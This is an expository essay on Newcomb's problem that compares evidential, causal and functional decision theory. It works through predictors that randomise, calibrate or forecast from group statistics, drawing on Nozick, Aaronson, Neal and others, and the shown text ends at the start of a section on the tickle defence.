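# Newcomb's problem with self-consistent, calibrated and randomised predictors

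## The problem, the three theories and the kinds of forecast

Newcomb's problem is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose when it is unsure what its options will bring. The agent faces a transparent box that holds $1,000 (K) and an opaque box that holds either $1,000,000 (M) or nothing. It may take only the opaque box (one-boxing) or both boxes (two-boxing). A predictor with a very good record has already forecast the choice. The predictor put M in the opaque box if it expected one-boxing, and left the box empty if it expected two-boxing. The agent knows these rules but not the forecast, and nothing it does now can change what is in the box.

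| | Predictor expected one-boxing | Predictor expected two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Agent takes one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Agent takes both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

William Newcomb, a physicist at the Lawrence Livermore laboratory in California, devised the problem in 1960 but never published it. The philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969, and Martin Gardner wrote a column about it in *Scientific American* in July 1973. So many readers wrote in that Gardner asked Nozick to go through the letters. Gardner reported the result in *Reflections on Newcomb's problem*. Of the first 148 letters, 89 favoured one box, 37 favoured two, 17 held that the conditions were impossible or inconsistent or that no such predictor could exist, and five proposed cheating. Nozick leaned towards taking two boxes. Newcomb would have taken one, according to *What does Newcomb's paradox teach us?* (Wolpert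 and Benford, 2010). Benford had worked with Newcomb and often discussed the problem with him.

One-boxers point out that people who take one box almost always leave with M, while people who take both almost always leave with K. Two-boxers compare the payoffs within each column of the table. The opaque box is already full or empty, and either way taking both boxes pays K more.

### Three ways to compute an expected utility

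The expected utility of an act is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Evidential, causal and functional decision theorists agree on this but disagree about which probabilities to use. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) expresses the disagreement in three formulas. E stands for an expected value, U for utility and "do" for an intervention, which is a hypothetical change to one variable that carries through to its effects and leaves everything else unchanged.

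- Evidential decision theory (EDT): choose the act with the highest E[U | act].
- Causal decision theory (CDT): choose the act with the highest E[U | do(act)].
- Functional decision theory (FDT): choose the policy with the highest E[U | do(policy)].

A policy specifies what the agent does, or with what probability, for each thing it might observe. An agent following EDT or CDT updates on what it has observed and then compares acts, whereas an agent following FDT compares whole policies without updating. Skipping the update matters only when there is something to observe.

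An evidential decision theorist asks how much money she would expect on learning that she had one-boxed, and how much on learning that she had two-boxed. Let R be the probability that the prediction is right, given the choice made, and let it be the same for both choices. Then:

EDT value of one box = R × M

EDT value of two boxes = (1 − R) × (M + K) + R × K = (1 − R) × M + K

At R = 0.9, as Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, works out, the values are $900,000 and $101,000, so she takes one box. She would do the same with a much worse predictor. One box has the higher value when R × M > (1 − R) × M + K, which rearranges to (2R − 1) × M > K and then to

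R > 1/2 + K/(2M) = 0.5005.

Many of Gardner's correspondents had found the same cutoff. It is close to one half because M is a thousand times K; if M were only ten times K, the cutoff would be 0.55. The calculation assumes that utility is proportional to money, and a different assumption would move the cutoff. Nozick presumed that at an accuracy of 0.6 everybody would take both boxes. Neal, a two-boxer, thinks Nozick was wrong and that many people would still take one.

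A causal decision theorist does not let the act change her opinion of the box. Let q be her probability that it is full. Since neither act can fill or empty it, q is the same in both lines:

CDT value of one box = q × M

CDT value of two boxes = q × M + K

Taking both boxes comes out ahead by K = $1,000 whatever q is, and R does not appear in the comparison. Suppose that R = 0.9 and that the causal theorist is already sure she will two-box, so that q = 0.1. She then expects $101,000 from taking both boxes, as the evidential theorist would. They disagree only about the expected value of leaving K behind, which she puts at $100,000 and the evidential theorist puts at $900,000.

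Nozick resisted the $900,000 because of a case about heredity, which he repeats in Gardner's column. A man does not know which of two men is his father. One of them carried a gene that kills in middle age and also produces a taste for scholarship. The man would enjoy an academic career slightly more than baseball, but he chooses baseball because that choice would be evidence that he lacks the gene. Nozick calls this reasoning "perfectly wild", since choosing a career cannot change who his father is. The conditional probabilities are correct but a poor guide to action. If the contents of the opaque box are like the gene, the player should take both boxes.

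FDT depends on the claim that the box is unlike the gene. In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) describe an agent who regards her decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function and asks which output would be best. A good predictor has a model of that function, so the agent and the model are like two calculators working on the same sum, and she cannot imagine one giving a different answer without imagining the same change in the other. When she considers two-boxing, she must therefore also consider a predictor who foresaw it. At 99% accuracy, Yudkowsky and Soares calculate expected payoffs of $990,000 for one box and $11,000 for two. At R = 0.9, the same method gives $900,000 and $101,000, which are the EDT figures. A gene, however, contains no model of anybody's reasoning. In a parallel case, where a lesion causes both a love of smoking and cancer but smoking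 itself is harmless, they agree with CDT that the agent should smoke.

Yudkowsky and Soares call this relation between a function and everything that depends on its output "subjunctive dependence". It has no agreed formal definition. An agent who will one-box has to work out what would be true if her decision function returned "two boxes", even though it is mathematically impossible for the function to return that on her inputs. Yudkowsky and Soares give the agent a graph of what depends on what, and they concede that nobody yet knows how to construct such a graph from observation. MacDermott and colleagues likewise find logical interventions too loosely formalised to show, even in principle, how an FDT agent could learn what she needs to know.

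The gap matters little in Newcomb's problem itself. If the agent already had her policy when the predictor examined her, the policy was a cause of the prediction, and an ordinary causal intervention on the policy leads to one-boxing. The gap becomes a problem in cases such as two copies of one program choosing in separate rooms, where neither copy's policy causes the other's.

One-boxers often support their view by pointing to the average winnings of people who follow each theory. Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, objects that writers on both sides claim that one theory outperforms another without defining good performance. The objection is fair and applies here. One-boxers win much more on average, but a causal theorist compares each choice with what the same person would have won by choosing differently with the boxes' contents unchanged. By that measure,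 every one-boxer won $1,000 less than they could have.

### What "reliable" leaves open

The formulas above use a single number, R, and the usual statement of the problem describes the predictor only as reliable. Several quite different predictors fit that description, and they do not all lead to the same choice.

A predictor's reliability may be only an average over everyone who has played. Isaac Levi argued in 1975, as Neal recounts, that a high overall success rate need not mean a high success rate for each choice. If 99 agents in every 100 two-box and the predictor always forecasts two-boxing, it is right 99% of the time, yet every one-boxer finds an empty box, and even an evidential theorist should take both boxes. Neal therefore requires R to be the same for one-boxers and two-boxers. He also requires that, given an agent's act, nothing she knows about herself should change the probability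 that the prediction is right, because a frequency in a population need not be the right probability for a member who knows things about herself that the statistics leave out.

An agent may, for example, know her probability p of one-boxing. In Neal's example, the predictor perceives p perfectly but has no further insight into the act. The following version keeps R at 0.9. Half of all agents one-box with p = 0.9 and the other half with p = 0.1, each using a chance device that the predictor cannot foresee. The predictor forecasts whichever act is likelier. Nine in ten of the agents who end up one-boxing come from the first group, so the forecast was right for 90% of one-boxers and, by symmetry, for 90% of two-boxers. An outside observer therefore records R = 0.9 for both choices. But an agent who knows that her own p is 0.9 can infer that the box is full. Once her device has selected an act,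 the act gives her no further evidence about the box, and both EDT and CDT imply that she would be $1,000 better off taking both boxes.

Once p is fixed, a forecast that depends only on p is statistically independent of the act. If the predictor forecasts one-boxing with probability s, it is right with probability s when the agent one-boxes and with probability 1 − s when she two-boxes. These two accuracies add up to 1, so they cannot both exceed one half. If an agent really leaves her choice to a chance device, a predictor that is 90% accurate about each act must therefore have some way of tracking the device's outcome.

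Wolpert and Benford use a related result to argue that one-boxers and two-boxers are playing different games. In the one-boxer's game, the agent sets p and the predictor sets its accuracy given each act. In the two-boxer's game, the predictor sets the chance that the box is full, and the agent independently sets her probability of one-boxing. If the accuracy is above one half, the two descriptions conflict unless the agent is certain to one-box or certain to two-box, so a complete statement of the problem has to specify which game it is. Neal replies that the second game discards the predictor's skill, which defines the problem, and that a forecast can be correlated with a choice that does not cause it. This reply works as a defence of CDT, since a causal theorist can accept the correlation and still take both boxes. However, the problem must still specify what the predictor reads when the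 agent randomises.

A predictor might also track the agent's policy. The distinction between act and policy matters if she can see the prediction before she chooses, and the word "reliable" does not settle whether she can either. An agent determined to do the opposite of whatever she sees predicted will falsify any forecast of her act that she is shown, but a forecast of her policy could still be correct. For this reason, MacDermott and colleagues recommend that accurate predictions in such problems depend on the agent's decision rule and not on her decision.

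A function can describe a predictor more exactly than the word "reliable". *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) uses a dependence function, which takes the agent's policy as input and returns the behaviour of whatever depends on it. In one of the paper's examples, the predictor tosses a fair coin half of the time to decide whether to fill the box. Otherwise it takes a faithful sample of what the agent would do and fills the box if the sample is one-boxing. If the agent one-boxes with probability p, the chance of a full box is 1/4 + p/2. This is 75% for a firm one-boxer and 25% for a firm two-boxer, and their expected winnings are $750,000 and $251,000. For the predictor who perceives p and forecasts the likelier act, the dependence function is a step function, with the box certainly empty when p is below one half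 and certainly full when p is above it.

### Self-consistent, calibrated and randomised forecasts

A forecast can be a probability. Let f be the probability the predictor assigns to the agent one-boxing, so that a definite prediction is the special case f = 1 or f = 0. If the agent learns f before she chooses, she may react to it. Her response function r(f) is the probability that she one-boxes after learning f. If she never learns f, then r(f) = p for every f.

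A forecast f is self-consistent if it is still right after the agent has reacted to it. This means that r(f) = f, so f is a fixed point of r. Suppose the agent becomes less likely to one-box as the forecast probability of one-boxing rises, with r(f) = 1 − f/2. Then the only self-consistent forecast is 2/3.

A forecast f is calibrated when a fraction f of all the agents who receive it one-box. For example, if the predictor assigns 0.7 to a thousand agents and 700 of them one-box, the forecast is calibrated.

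In a randomised forecast, the predictor chooses at random which definite prediction to make, or whether to fill the box. For an agent with p = 0.7, the predictor might spin a wheel that has a 70% chance of stopping at "one-boxing", and fill the box if it does.

Calibration constrains the forecast for an individual agent much less than self-consistency does. The thousand agents with the forecast 0.7 might be 700 people who would one-box no matter what and 300 who would never one-box. The forecast then matches the group but is wrong about every member's probability of one-boxing. Inferring calibration from self-consistency is safer. If a thousand agents share one response function and choose independently, a self-consistent forecast announced to all of them will also be calibrated, apart from sampling error.

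Randomising by the predictor is easily confused with randomising by the agent, because both can leave the box full with the same probability. Suppose a predictor reads a firm one-boxer (p = 1) correctly but reverses its forecast at random one time in ten. The box is full with probability 0.9, and she expects $900,000. For a firm two-boxer, the box would be full with probability 0.1, so the act is strong evidence about the contents. Now suppose an agent performs a mixed act, leaving her choice to a chance device that selects one box with probability p = 0.9. The predictor perceives p and uses a separate random draw to fill the box with probability 0.9. She expects $900,100, since one time in ten she also collects K. But the box is just as likely to be full when the device selects two boxes as when it selects one, so her choice of p is evidence about the contents but the selected act is not.

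Neal regards randomisation by the predictor as uncontroversial, since a predictor may need it to be equally accurate about one-boxers and two-boxers. Randomisation by the agent is disputed, and in Nozick's original version the predictor leaves the opaque box empty if it expects the agent to randomise.

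## When the agent tosses a coin: three rules for filling the box

An agent may let a coin, possibly a weighted one, choose for her, so that she takes one box with probability p. The predictor knows p but cannot foresee how the coin will land. A complete statement of the problem therefore needs a rule for how the predictor fills the box given p. Writers on Newcomb's problem have used at least three. Under the penalty rule, the predictor leaves the box empty for anyone who randomises. Under the matching rule, it fills the box with probability p. Under the threshold rule, it fills the box if p is at least 1/2.

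One formula covers all three. Let s be the probability that the box is full, given p. The agent gets the contents of the opaque box however the coin lands, and she gets K only if it lands on two boxes. Her expected winnings are therefore

s × M + (1 − p) × K.

The second term falls by $10 for every percentage point she adds to p. The first depends on the rule.

### What a coin earns under each rule

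Nozick put the penalty for randomising in an endnote to his 1969 paper, while Gardner's column includes it in the main statement of the problem. The rule makes s equal to 1 when p = 1 and 0 for every other p. An agent who tosses a fair coin can expect $500, half of what a firm two-boxer gets. The best p is 1, but even an agent with p = 0.9999 finds an empty box and can expect ten cents.

The matching rule comes from the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *PHYS771 Lecture 18*, who gave it in reply to a student who asked why a coin would not get the player out of the paradox. Here s = p, and Aaronson adds up the three outcomes that pay anything:

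p² × M + p(1 − p) × (M + K) + (1 − p)² × K = pM + (1 − p)K.

Each percentage point added to p adds $9,990 to the expected winnings, so the best p is again 1. Aaronson concludes that randomness does not change the paradox. The same rule describes a predictor that simulates the agent once, using a separate coin toss. A reader of the forum post *Cheating Omega* proposed a version without a lottery, in which the predictor removes a share of the money equal to the probability of two-boxing. The box then holds exactly pM, and the expected winnings stay the same.

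A matching predictor is right when its lottery and the agent's coin agree, which happens with probability p² + (1 − p)². This is 0.82 at p = 0.9 and 1/2 at p = 1/2. A reader of Aaronson's 2005 blog post *Dude, it's like you read my mind* objected that a coin would therefore defeat the predictor. Aaronson replied that the predictor does not need perfect accuracy, because knowing the probabilities is enough to make one-boxing the most profitable policy. His reply is correct for the matching rule but not for the threshold rule.

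In *Cheating Omega* the player tosses two quantum coins, whose results no examination of her brain or surroundings could reveal in advance, and takes both boxes only if both land tails, so her probability p of one-boxing is 3/4. A predictor that must make a definite forecast is most likely to be right if it forecasts one-boxing, so it fills the box, and she averages $1,000,250. She can do better by lowering p. As long as p is at least 1/2, the box is full and she expects M + (1 − p)K, which reaches its maximum of $1,000,500 at p = 1/2, where the predictor is right half the time. This assumes that the predictor fills the box when p is exactly 1/2. If it fills the box only when p is above 1/2, a fair coin earns $500 and there is no best policy, since the player can always gain a little by lowering p closer to 1/2.

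The coin keeps its advantage when the predictor makes mistakes. If the predictor reverses its forecast one time in a hundred, the two quantum coins earn $990,250, compared with $990,000 for firm one-boxing and $11,000 for firm two-boxing. More generally, if the predictor acts on its forecast with probability R and reverses it otherwise, a fair coin earns RM + K/2 and a firm two-boxer earns (1 − R)M + K. The coin does better than the two-boxer whenever R exceeds 1/2 + K/(4M), or 0.50025.

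| Rule | Chance that the box is full | A fair coin earns | Best p | Best p earns | Predictor's accuracy at best p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty | 1 if p = 1, otherwise 0 | $500 | 1 | $1,000,000 | 1 |
| Matching | p | $500,500 | 1 | $1,000,000 | 1 |
| Threshold | 1 if p ≥ 1/2, otherwise 0 | $1,000,500 | 1/2 | $1,000,500 | 1/2 |

In the last row, the predictor knows the agent's p but has no idea what she will do. Its accuracy is 0.5, and in the standard problem an evidential theorist takes both boxes if the accuracy is below 0.5005. Yet here the agent owes almost all her winnings to the predictor's knowledge of her. Neal mentions another way to score such a predictor, which counts a forecast of one-boxing as correct whenever p is at least 1/2, and the threshold predictor never errs by that standard.

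### Choosing p, and choosing after the toss

In the first case, the agent chooses only p, because the coin is wired to a mechanism that opens the boxes. If she follows EDT, she chooses the best p in the table, which is 1 under the penalty and matching rules and 1/2 under the threshold rule. Her choice of p is evidence of what the predictor read, so she expects the box to be filled differently for each p she considers.

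CDT recommends p = 0 under all three rules. The causal theorist holds fixed her probability q that the box is full, so she values a coin at qM + (1 − p)K, which rises as p falls. The predictor knows that her p is 0, so she leaves with $1,000. Newcomb's problem therefore never gives her a reason to pay for a coin, although problems in which every definite prediction is self-defeating may.

CDT's answer changes if the agent can fix p before the predictor examines her, because her choice then affects how the box is filled. CDT then gives the same recommendations as EDT. A commenter on Aaronson's post called this a standard case of time-inconsistency, in which it is best to be a one-boxer until the predictor has collected its last data and to take both boxes afterwards. Aaronson answered that the problem is strange because it treats the two moments as identical. Most causal theorists would deny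 that it does, since the problem as usually stated puts the filling before the choice.

EDT has a similar difficulty once the agent is free to disregard the coin. As in the earlier case of an agent who knows her own p, the act the coin selects gives her no further evidence about the box. Her probability that it is full stays at 1 under the threshold rule with p = 1/2, and at p under the matching rule. So EDT now agrees with CDT that she should take both boxes, even if the coin selected one-boxing.

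But an agent who follows this advice takes both boxes whichever way the coin lands, so her probability of one-boxing was always 0, not 1/2. A predictor that accounts for this leaves the box empty, and she wins $1,000. An evidential theorist who foresees this would want the mechanism to open the boxes for her, which would be worth up to $999,500 under the threshold rule.

The advice to overrule the coin also depends on her being certain of p. If she is unsure whether she is someone who obeys coins, disobeying this one is evidence that she is not, and so evidence that the box is empty. She should obey if disobeying would lower her probability of a full box by more than K/M, which is one in a thousand. EDT's verdict after the toss therefore holds only for an agent who knows herself almost perfectly but did not foresee what she is about to do.

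FDT recommends the same values of p as EDT. It also recommends obeying the coin, because the agent evaluates a whole policy, including what she will do after the toss. Yudkowsky and Soares hold that if an agent is nondeterministic, the tie between her act and the prediction is "weakened, but not eliminated". Here the tie remains because the predictor's model and the agent share p, though they don't share the toss. When she imagines choosing another p, she imagines the box being filled differently, but when she imagines the coin landing the other way, she leaves the filling unchanged. Under the threshold rule, this agent earns $1,000,500 on average. But half of the time she walks away from $1,000 beside a box she knows is full, and a causal theorist will object to that as strongly as in the original problem.

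### Is the penalty arbitrary?

Neal calls the ban on randomising "unmotivated". Randomising is a common strategy in games, and Neal finds banning it as odd as leaving the box empty for anyone whose deliberation involves logarithms, a rule nobody would take seriously. Arbital's encyclopaedia entry *Newcomb's Problem* also objects that the penalty for randomising violates "algorithm-independence", the requirement that payoffs depend on what the agent chooses and not on how she reaches the choice. Yudkowsky and Soares likewise consider it fair to reward or punish people for predictions about their actions, but unfair to do so for their decision procedures.

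Whether the penalty falls on the wrong side of that line depends on what counts as an action. Using logarithms need not affect behaviour, since an agent can use them and still be certain to one-box. Choosing by coin toss does affect it, because if a thousand people with p = 1/2 play the game, about five hundred take both boxes. If the agent is free to choose p, then p is as much one of her options as the act is in the standard problem. The matching and threshold rules also depend on p, so it would be hard to accept them while objecting to the penalty on this ground. Neal's comparison works better against a penalty for any use of a coin, which would also apply to someone who tossed one to decide which argument to think about first but was certain to one-box either way.

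The case for the penalty is easier to see if we treat it as a strict threshold. Suppose the predictor fills the box when p is at least t. For any t above zero, the best policy is then p = t, which earns M + (1 − t)K, and the predictor is right about that agent with probability t. The threshold rule sets t at 1/2 and so rewards the agent for being as unpredictable as possible. The penalty sets t at 1, which removes the reward and preserves the predictor's good record. A reader of *Cheating Omega* objected that no agent can reach p = 1, if only because she might die before choosing, and that her best remaining option would be to two-box. Another reader's figure of 99.95% answers the objection, and with t = 0.9995 a coin can add at most 50 cents.

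A strict threshold makes the predictor less accurate about people who randomise anyway. For any given p, a definite forecast is most likely to be right if it names the more probable act. A penalising predictor leaves the box empty for an agent who one-boxes with probability p = 0.99, and if an empty box counts as a forecast of two-boxing, the predictor is wrong about her 99 times in 100. *Cheating Omega* raises the open question of whether, in repeated play, the predictor should punish players who use dice when punishing them would spoil the record that later players rely on.

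Neal is therefore right that accuracy alone gives no reason for the penalty. The reason for it is the incentives it creates, and Nozick needed a clause like it for his players to keep trusting the predictor. Neal suggests that the issue can usually be ignored because participants in the standard problem have no reason to randomise. That is true under the matching rule, but under the threshold rule anyone who chooses p by EDT or FDT has a reason to toss a coin, because doing so raises their expected payoff by $500.

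### Coins that the predictor can compute

All of this assumes that the predictor cannot foresee how the coin will land. An agent can also randomise in her head. In Neal's example, she takes one box if the digits of her phone number add up to an even number, which she does not know until she adds them. The player in Aaronson's post counts the letters in some words she has just thought of, gets 27, and takes one box because 27 is odd.

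A predictor that can do the same calculation as the agent can foresee these choices, even though they are random to the agent. The three rules depend on the probability of one-boxing given everything the predictor knows, which here is either 0 or 1. At those values, all three rules fill the box for an agent who will one-box and leave it empty for one who will not. Arbital avoids the penalty in the same way, by supposing that the predictor can foresee coin flips.

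The problem is then the original one. Before she adds up the digits, the agent expects $500,500 from her method, since she thinks she is equally likely to win M or K. A fair coin under the matching rule has the same average, but can also leave her with nothing or $1,001,000. After she adds them up, her act is still evidence about the box, because the predictor also foresaw whether she would abide by the result. EDT and FDT recommend ignoring the digits and taking one box, and CDT recommends ignoring them and taking both.

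People are often more predictable than they think when they try to be random. Aaronson once wrote a simple program that guessed which of two keys a person would press next. For most of the students who tried it, the program was right between 70% and 80% of the time. Aaronson could not beat it even though he knew how it worked. One student held it to 50%, saying he "just used his free will". This was an informal classroom demonstration, and the program could learn from a long run of key presses, whereas Newcomb's predictor must predict a single choice.

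But a predictor would not need to be nearly that good. Suppose it correctly predicts a mental toss 70% of the time, fills the box accordingly, and is equally accurate about both acts. An evidential theorist still takes one box after the toss, because 0.7 is well above her cutoff. *Cheating Omega* requires a physical source of randomness because a good enough predictor could reproduce the output of an ordinary computer algorithm.

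## A predictor that forecasts from group statistics

A predictor can be 70% or 80% accurate without any insight into how a particular person thinks. Neal, a statistician at the University of Toronto, describes one that sorts people into categories by facts such as place of birth, height, brain volume and whether they have ever taken a philosophy course. It then forecasts each person's choice from how often members of the same category took one box in earlier trials. Several philosophers have dismissed Newcomb's problem as science fiction, and Neal wants a version that a rich person with few scruples could actually stage.

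Neal places two conditions on the accuracy R, which he labels (i) and (k). Condition (i) requires R to be the same for one-boxers and two-boxers. Condition (k) requires R to also be the agent's own probability that the prediction is right, given her act and everything she knows about herself, including the headache she has developed while deliberating. EDT uses the agent's own probabilities, so she can put the published R into the formula only if condition (k) holds.

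Suppose that half the population belongs to a group in which 80% take one box, and the other half to a group in which 20% do. The predictor fills the box for everyone in the first group and for nobody in the second. Out of every 100 people, 40 one-boxers come from the first group and 10 from the second, so 80% of one-boxers find a full box. By symmetry, 80% of two-boxers find an empty one, so condition (i) holds with R = 0.8. If an agent has no idea which group she belongs to, her expected payoff is $800,000 for taking one box and $201,000 for taking two, so according to EDT, she should take one.

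If she knows her group and how the predictor treats it, condition (k) fails. In the first group the box is full whatever she does, so she gets $1,000,000 by taking one box or $1,001,000 by taking both. In the second it is empty, so she gets nothing or $1,000. Under both EDT and CDT, she should then take both boxes. The same was true of the earlier agent who knew her own probability p of one-boxing, but here nobody needs to choose at random, and every member of both groups may have a firm intention.

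*The philosopher's paradox* (Viger, Hoefer and Viger, 2019) sets the problem on a game show, where an oracle called Cassandra interviews the contestants and is right 99% of the time. A single parent of three takes one box and wins M. The next contestant is a philosophy graduate student, and Cassandra has asked her only whether she is one. The student reasons that the box is already full or empty, takes both boxes and leaves with K. Viger and colleagues favour taking one box, and Neal suspects them of mocking her. He points out that she could have worked out that the opaque box was empty. She knew how philosophy students choose, because her classmates had just scoffed at the parent for passing up $1,000, and she knew that Cassandra had based the prediction only on her being a philosophy student. An evidential theorist in her position would also have taken both boxes.

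Neal tries to repair the story by making the student a newcomer, a former military intelligence officer who has not heard what her classmates think. She might then treat her own choice as a sign of what philosophy students generally do, and so of what Cassandra predicted. But she might think that a former intelligence officer is an unusual philosophy student and that Cassandra's record is weak evidence about people like her, in which case condition (k) fails again.

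Viger and colleagues' argument for one-boxing assumes a better predictor than their Cassandra. They compare a decision to a golf swing. The follow-through comes after the ball has gone, yet a golfer who plans to stop short will hit the ball badly, because the swing is a single movement. A rational person's choice likewise has to fit the state of mind the predictor examined, so she cannot vary the choice while holding that state fixed. This is plausible if the predictor examined the dispositions that lead to the choice, but it fails for the student on the show, who would have given Cassandra the same answer whichever way she later chose.

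### Equal accuracy for both choices

With the 80% and 20% groups, the predictor is equally accurate about both choices if it forecasts the majority choice in each group, but only because the groups mirror each other. In one of Neal's examples, 80% of the population belong to a group in which 5% take one box, and the rest to a group in which 55% do. Forecasting the majority choice in each group is then right for 73% of one-boxers and 89% of two-boxers. To make these rates equal, the predictor must forecast one-boxing for everyone in the smaller group and for about 14% of the larger one, chosen at random. It is then right for 77% of both one-boxers and two-boxers. Satisfying condition (i) therefore lowers its overall accuracy from 87% to 77%.

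The predictor may even have to forecast against a group's majority choice. Suppose that all one-boxers come from a group that makes up a tenth of the population, and that 40% of this group take one box. The highest accuracy the predictor can have for both one-boxers and two-boxers is 94%. To reach it, the predictor must forecast one-boxing for 94% of the group, although 60% of its members two-box.

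Collecting the statistics would take some deceit. People's answers to a hypothetical question are a poor guide to what they would do with real money, so the predictor has to run trials before it has any skill. It tells a sample of people that its accuracy is, say, 0.7, and perhaps bribes others to vouch for it. If their choices don't permit that accuracy, it tries again with new people and a lower figure, until it can achieve the accuracy it claims. This could fail, because people who hear 0.7 might behave in a way that permits only 0.65, people who hear 0.65 in a way that permits only 0.6, and so on down to 0.5. Neal thinks this is unlikely, because he sees little reason for people to become less predictable as the claimed accuracy falls.

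Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky came close to such a trial in an experiment published in 1992, which Neal reviews. Forty participants read that a computer program had predicted their choice from their answers to earlier questions, and that 92% of one-boxers had found a full box, against 17% of two-boxers. The program was fictitious. Of the participants, 65% took one box. Shafir and Tversky afterwards found a simple rule that would have correctly predicted, from the earlier answers, the choices of 70% of the one-boxers and 71% of the two-boxers. Neal notes that these figures are probably too high, because the experimenters chose the rule using the same forty people. The stakes were also only about a dollar. Even so, EDT recommends one-boxing if the predictor's accuracy is above 0.5005, and a real predictor could exceed that while falling well short of 70%.

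### How much the agent can know about herself

Condition (k) holds if and only if the agent does not know her category and has no evidence about it beyond the size of each category. This is implausible for categories based on age or height, but plausible for those based on brain volume or gene variants. The condition can hold even if she knows how often members of each category one-box and how the predictor treats each category.

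It can also hold if she knows her category but has no idea how its members choose. Neal models such an agent as starting with the same wide range of guesses about every category, then ruling out those inconsistent with the predictor's stated accuracy. She should trust the stated accuracy if the categories are equally large, since nothing distinguishes hers from the others, but adjust it if their sizes differ. For example, if the stated accuracy is 0.7 and two categories contain 80% and 20% of the population, she should be about 72% confident in the prediction if she belongs to the larger category and 63% if she belongs to the smaller.

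The agent's confidence in the prediction depends more on her act when she has strong opinions about the categories. In the most lopsided case that Neal computes, the agent belongs to the smaller category and expects two-boxing to be common, especially in the larger one. She should then be 77% confident that the prediction is correct if she takes one box but only 29% confident if she takes both, which clearly violates condition (k). EDT still recommends taking one box. On her figures, the opaque box is full with probability 0.769 if she takes one box and 0.713 if she takes both, so she expects $769,000 from one-boxing and $714,000 from two-boxing.

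In general, let a be the probability that the box is full if she one-boxes, and b the probability if she two-boxes. EDT favours one box when a × M exceeds b × M + K, or when

a − b > K/M = 0.001.

Condition (k) is therefore much stricter than it needs to be just to make EDT and CDT disagree. An evidential theorist will take both boxes only if private knowledge removes almost all of the evidence that the act gives about the prediction.

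### Why calibration is not enough

Even when a forecast is calibrated, her choice can give her no evidence about what is in the box. Suppose that half of a population one-boxes, and the predictor assigns f = 0.5 to everybody and fills each box by tossing a coin. Its forecast is perfectly calibrated, but one-boxers and two-boxers are equally likely to find a full box. The expected payoff is therefore $500,000 for one-boxing and $501,000 for two-boxing, so EDT recommends taking both boxes.

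What matters is how much the forecasts vary from one person to another. Suppose that each agent receives a calibrated forecast f, which she never learns, and that the predictor fills her box by lot with probability f. Let m be the mean forecast, which is also the overall share of one-boxers. Among agents with the same f, the lot is independent of the act, so a share f² of them one-box and find a full box. Averaging over the population gives

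P(full | one box) = E[f²] / m

P(full | two boxes) = (m − E[f²]) / (1 − m).

Subtracting the second from the first and putting both over a common denominator gives

(E[f²] − m²) / (m(1 − m)) = Var(f) / (m(1 − m)).

Var(f) is the variance of the forecasts, the average squared distance between a forecast and the mean. The denominator is the variance of the choices, with one-boxing counted as 1 and two-boxing as 0. The ratio is therefore the share of the variation in people's choices that the forecasts account for. It is 0 when everybody gets the same forecast, and 1 when every forecast is 0 or 1 and therefore right.

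For the two equal groups that one-box at rates of 0.8 and 0.2, m is 0.5 and the variance is 0.3² = 0.09, so the ratio is 0.09/0.25 = 0.36. The box is full for 68% of one-boxers and 32% of two-boxers. An agent who thinks she is typical of the population and doesn't know her group expects $680,000 from one-boxing and $321,000 from two-boxing. The lot weakens the evidence, since the box was full for 80% of one-boxers and 20% of two-boxers when the predictor filled every box in one group and none in the other.

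EDT recommends one box only if the ratio exceeds K/M = 0.001, but a small difference between groups is enough for that. Two groups of equal size that one-box at rates of 52% and 48% have a ratio of 0.0016, and EDT values one-boxing at $500,800 and two-boxing at $500,200. At 51% and 49%, the ratio is 0.0004, and EDT recommends both boxes. In all these cases, EDT recommends both boxes to an agent who learns her f, because the opaque box is then full with probability f whatever she does.

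### One forecast for the whole population

In what Neal calls the impersonal Newcomb problem, the predictor makes the same forecast for everybody. It fills every box if most people in the population would take one box, and leaves every box empty if most would take two. The participants learn the value of a number R and that the share of one-boxers is either R or 1 − R, but not which.

The announcement has to be true, and it may affect how people choose. The predictor therefore guesses a share of one-boxers, announces the corresponding R to a sample of people, and checks whether their choices match the guess. Suppose the share of one-boxers is 0.4 less than the announced R. If the predictor guesses 20% and announces R = 0.8, 40% take one box. If it then guesses 40% and announces R = 0.6, 20% take one box. Using each result as the next guess would make it alternate between 20% and 40% forever.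 But if it guesses 30% and announces R = 0.7, 30% take one box, so the statement that the share is either 70% or 30% is true. Neal notes that a suitable share exists as long as people's behaviour changes continuously with R and they do not split evenly when they hear R = 0.5.

The predictor is always right about one choice and always wrong about the other, so condition (i) fails. Condition (k) can hold all the same. Suppose that the agent thinks the two possible shares equally likely and regards herself as a typical member of the population. If she takes one box, her probability that one-boxers are the majority is

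0.5R / (0.5R + 0.5(1 − R)) = R.

At R = 0.7, the agent expects $700,000 from taking one box and $301,000 from taking both, so EDT recommends taking one. CDT still recommends taking both. The agent must know little about how others choose, so Neal advises against using philosophy students and suggests a population such as Canadians who bought a can of tomato soup in the last week.

One-boxers often ask two-boxers why they are not rich. Neal argues that this is no objection to two-boxing here, because either everybody finds M or nobody does, and two-boxers always leave with $1,000 more than one-boxers. In the illustration, every opaque box is empty, and the 30% who took one box expecting to be rich leave with nothing.

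This holds within a single population, but a one-boxer could pool several populations. Imagine many towns of equal size, half with 70% one-boxers and half with 30%. Across all the towns, one-boxers average $700,000 and two-boxers $301,000, the same figures EDT gives. Within each town, however, two-boxers get $1,000 more. The pooled average favours one-boxers because most of them live in the towns with full boxes, and no individual can move her town into that half by taking one box. A causal theorist will therefore compare people within a town. An evidential theorist who doesn't know which kind of town she lives in will reply that her choice is evidence about which kind it is.

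### The tickle defence and Neal's case for two boxes

Neal's argument for two-boxing starts from the smoking lesion, the case in which a lesion causes both a love of smoking and cancer. Almost everyone agrees that the agent should smoke, although smoking is evidence of cancer. Ellery Eells tried to reconcile EDT with this verdict through the tickle defence. The lesion makes people smoke by giving them a desire to smoke, and the agent can feel this desire (the "tickle") before she decides. The desire is already evidence of the lesion. Once she takes it into account, smoking is no further evidence, so EDT also recommends smoking.

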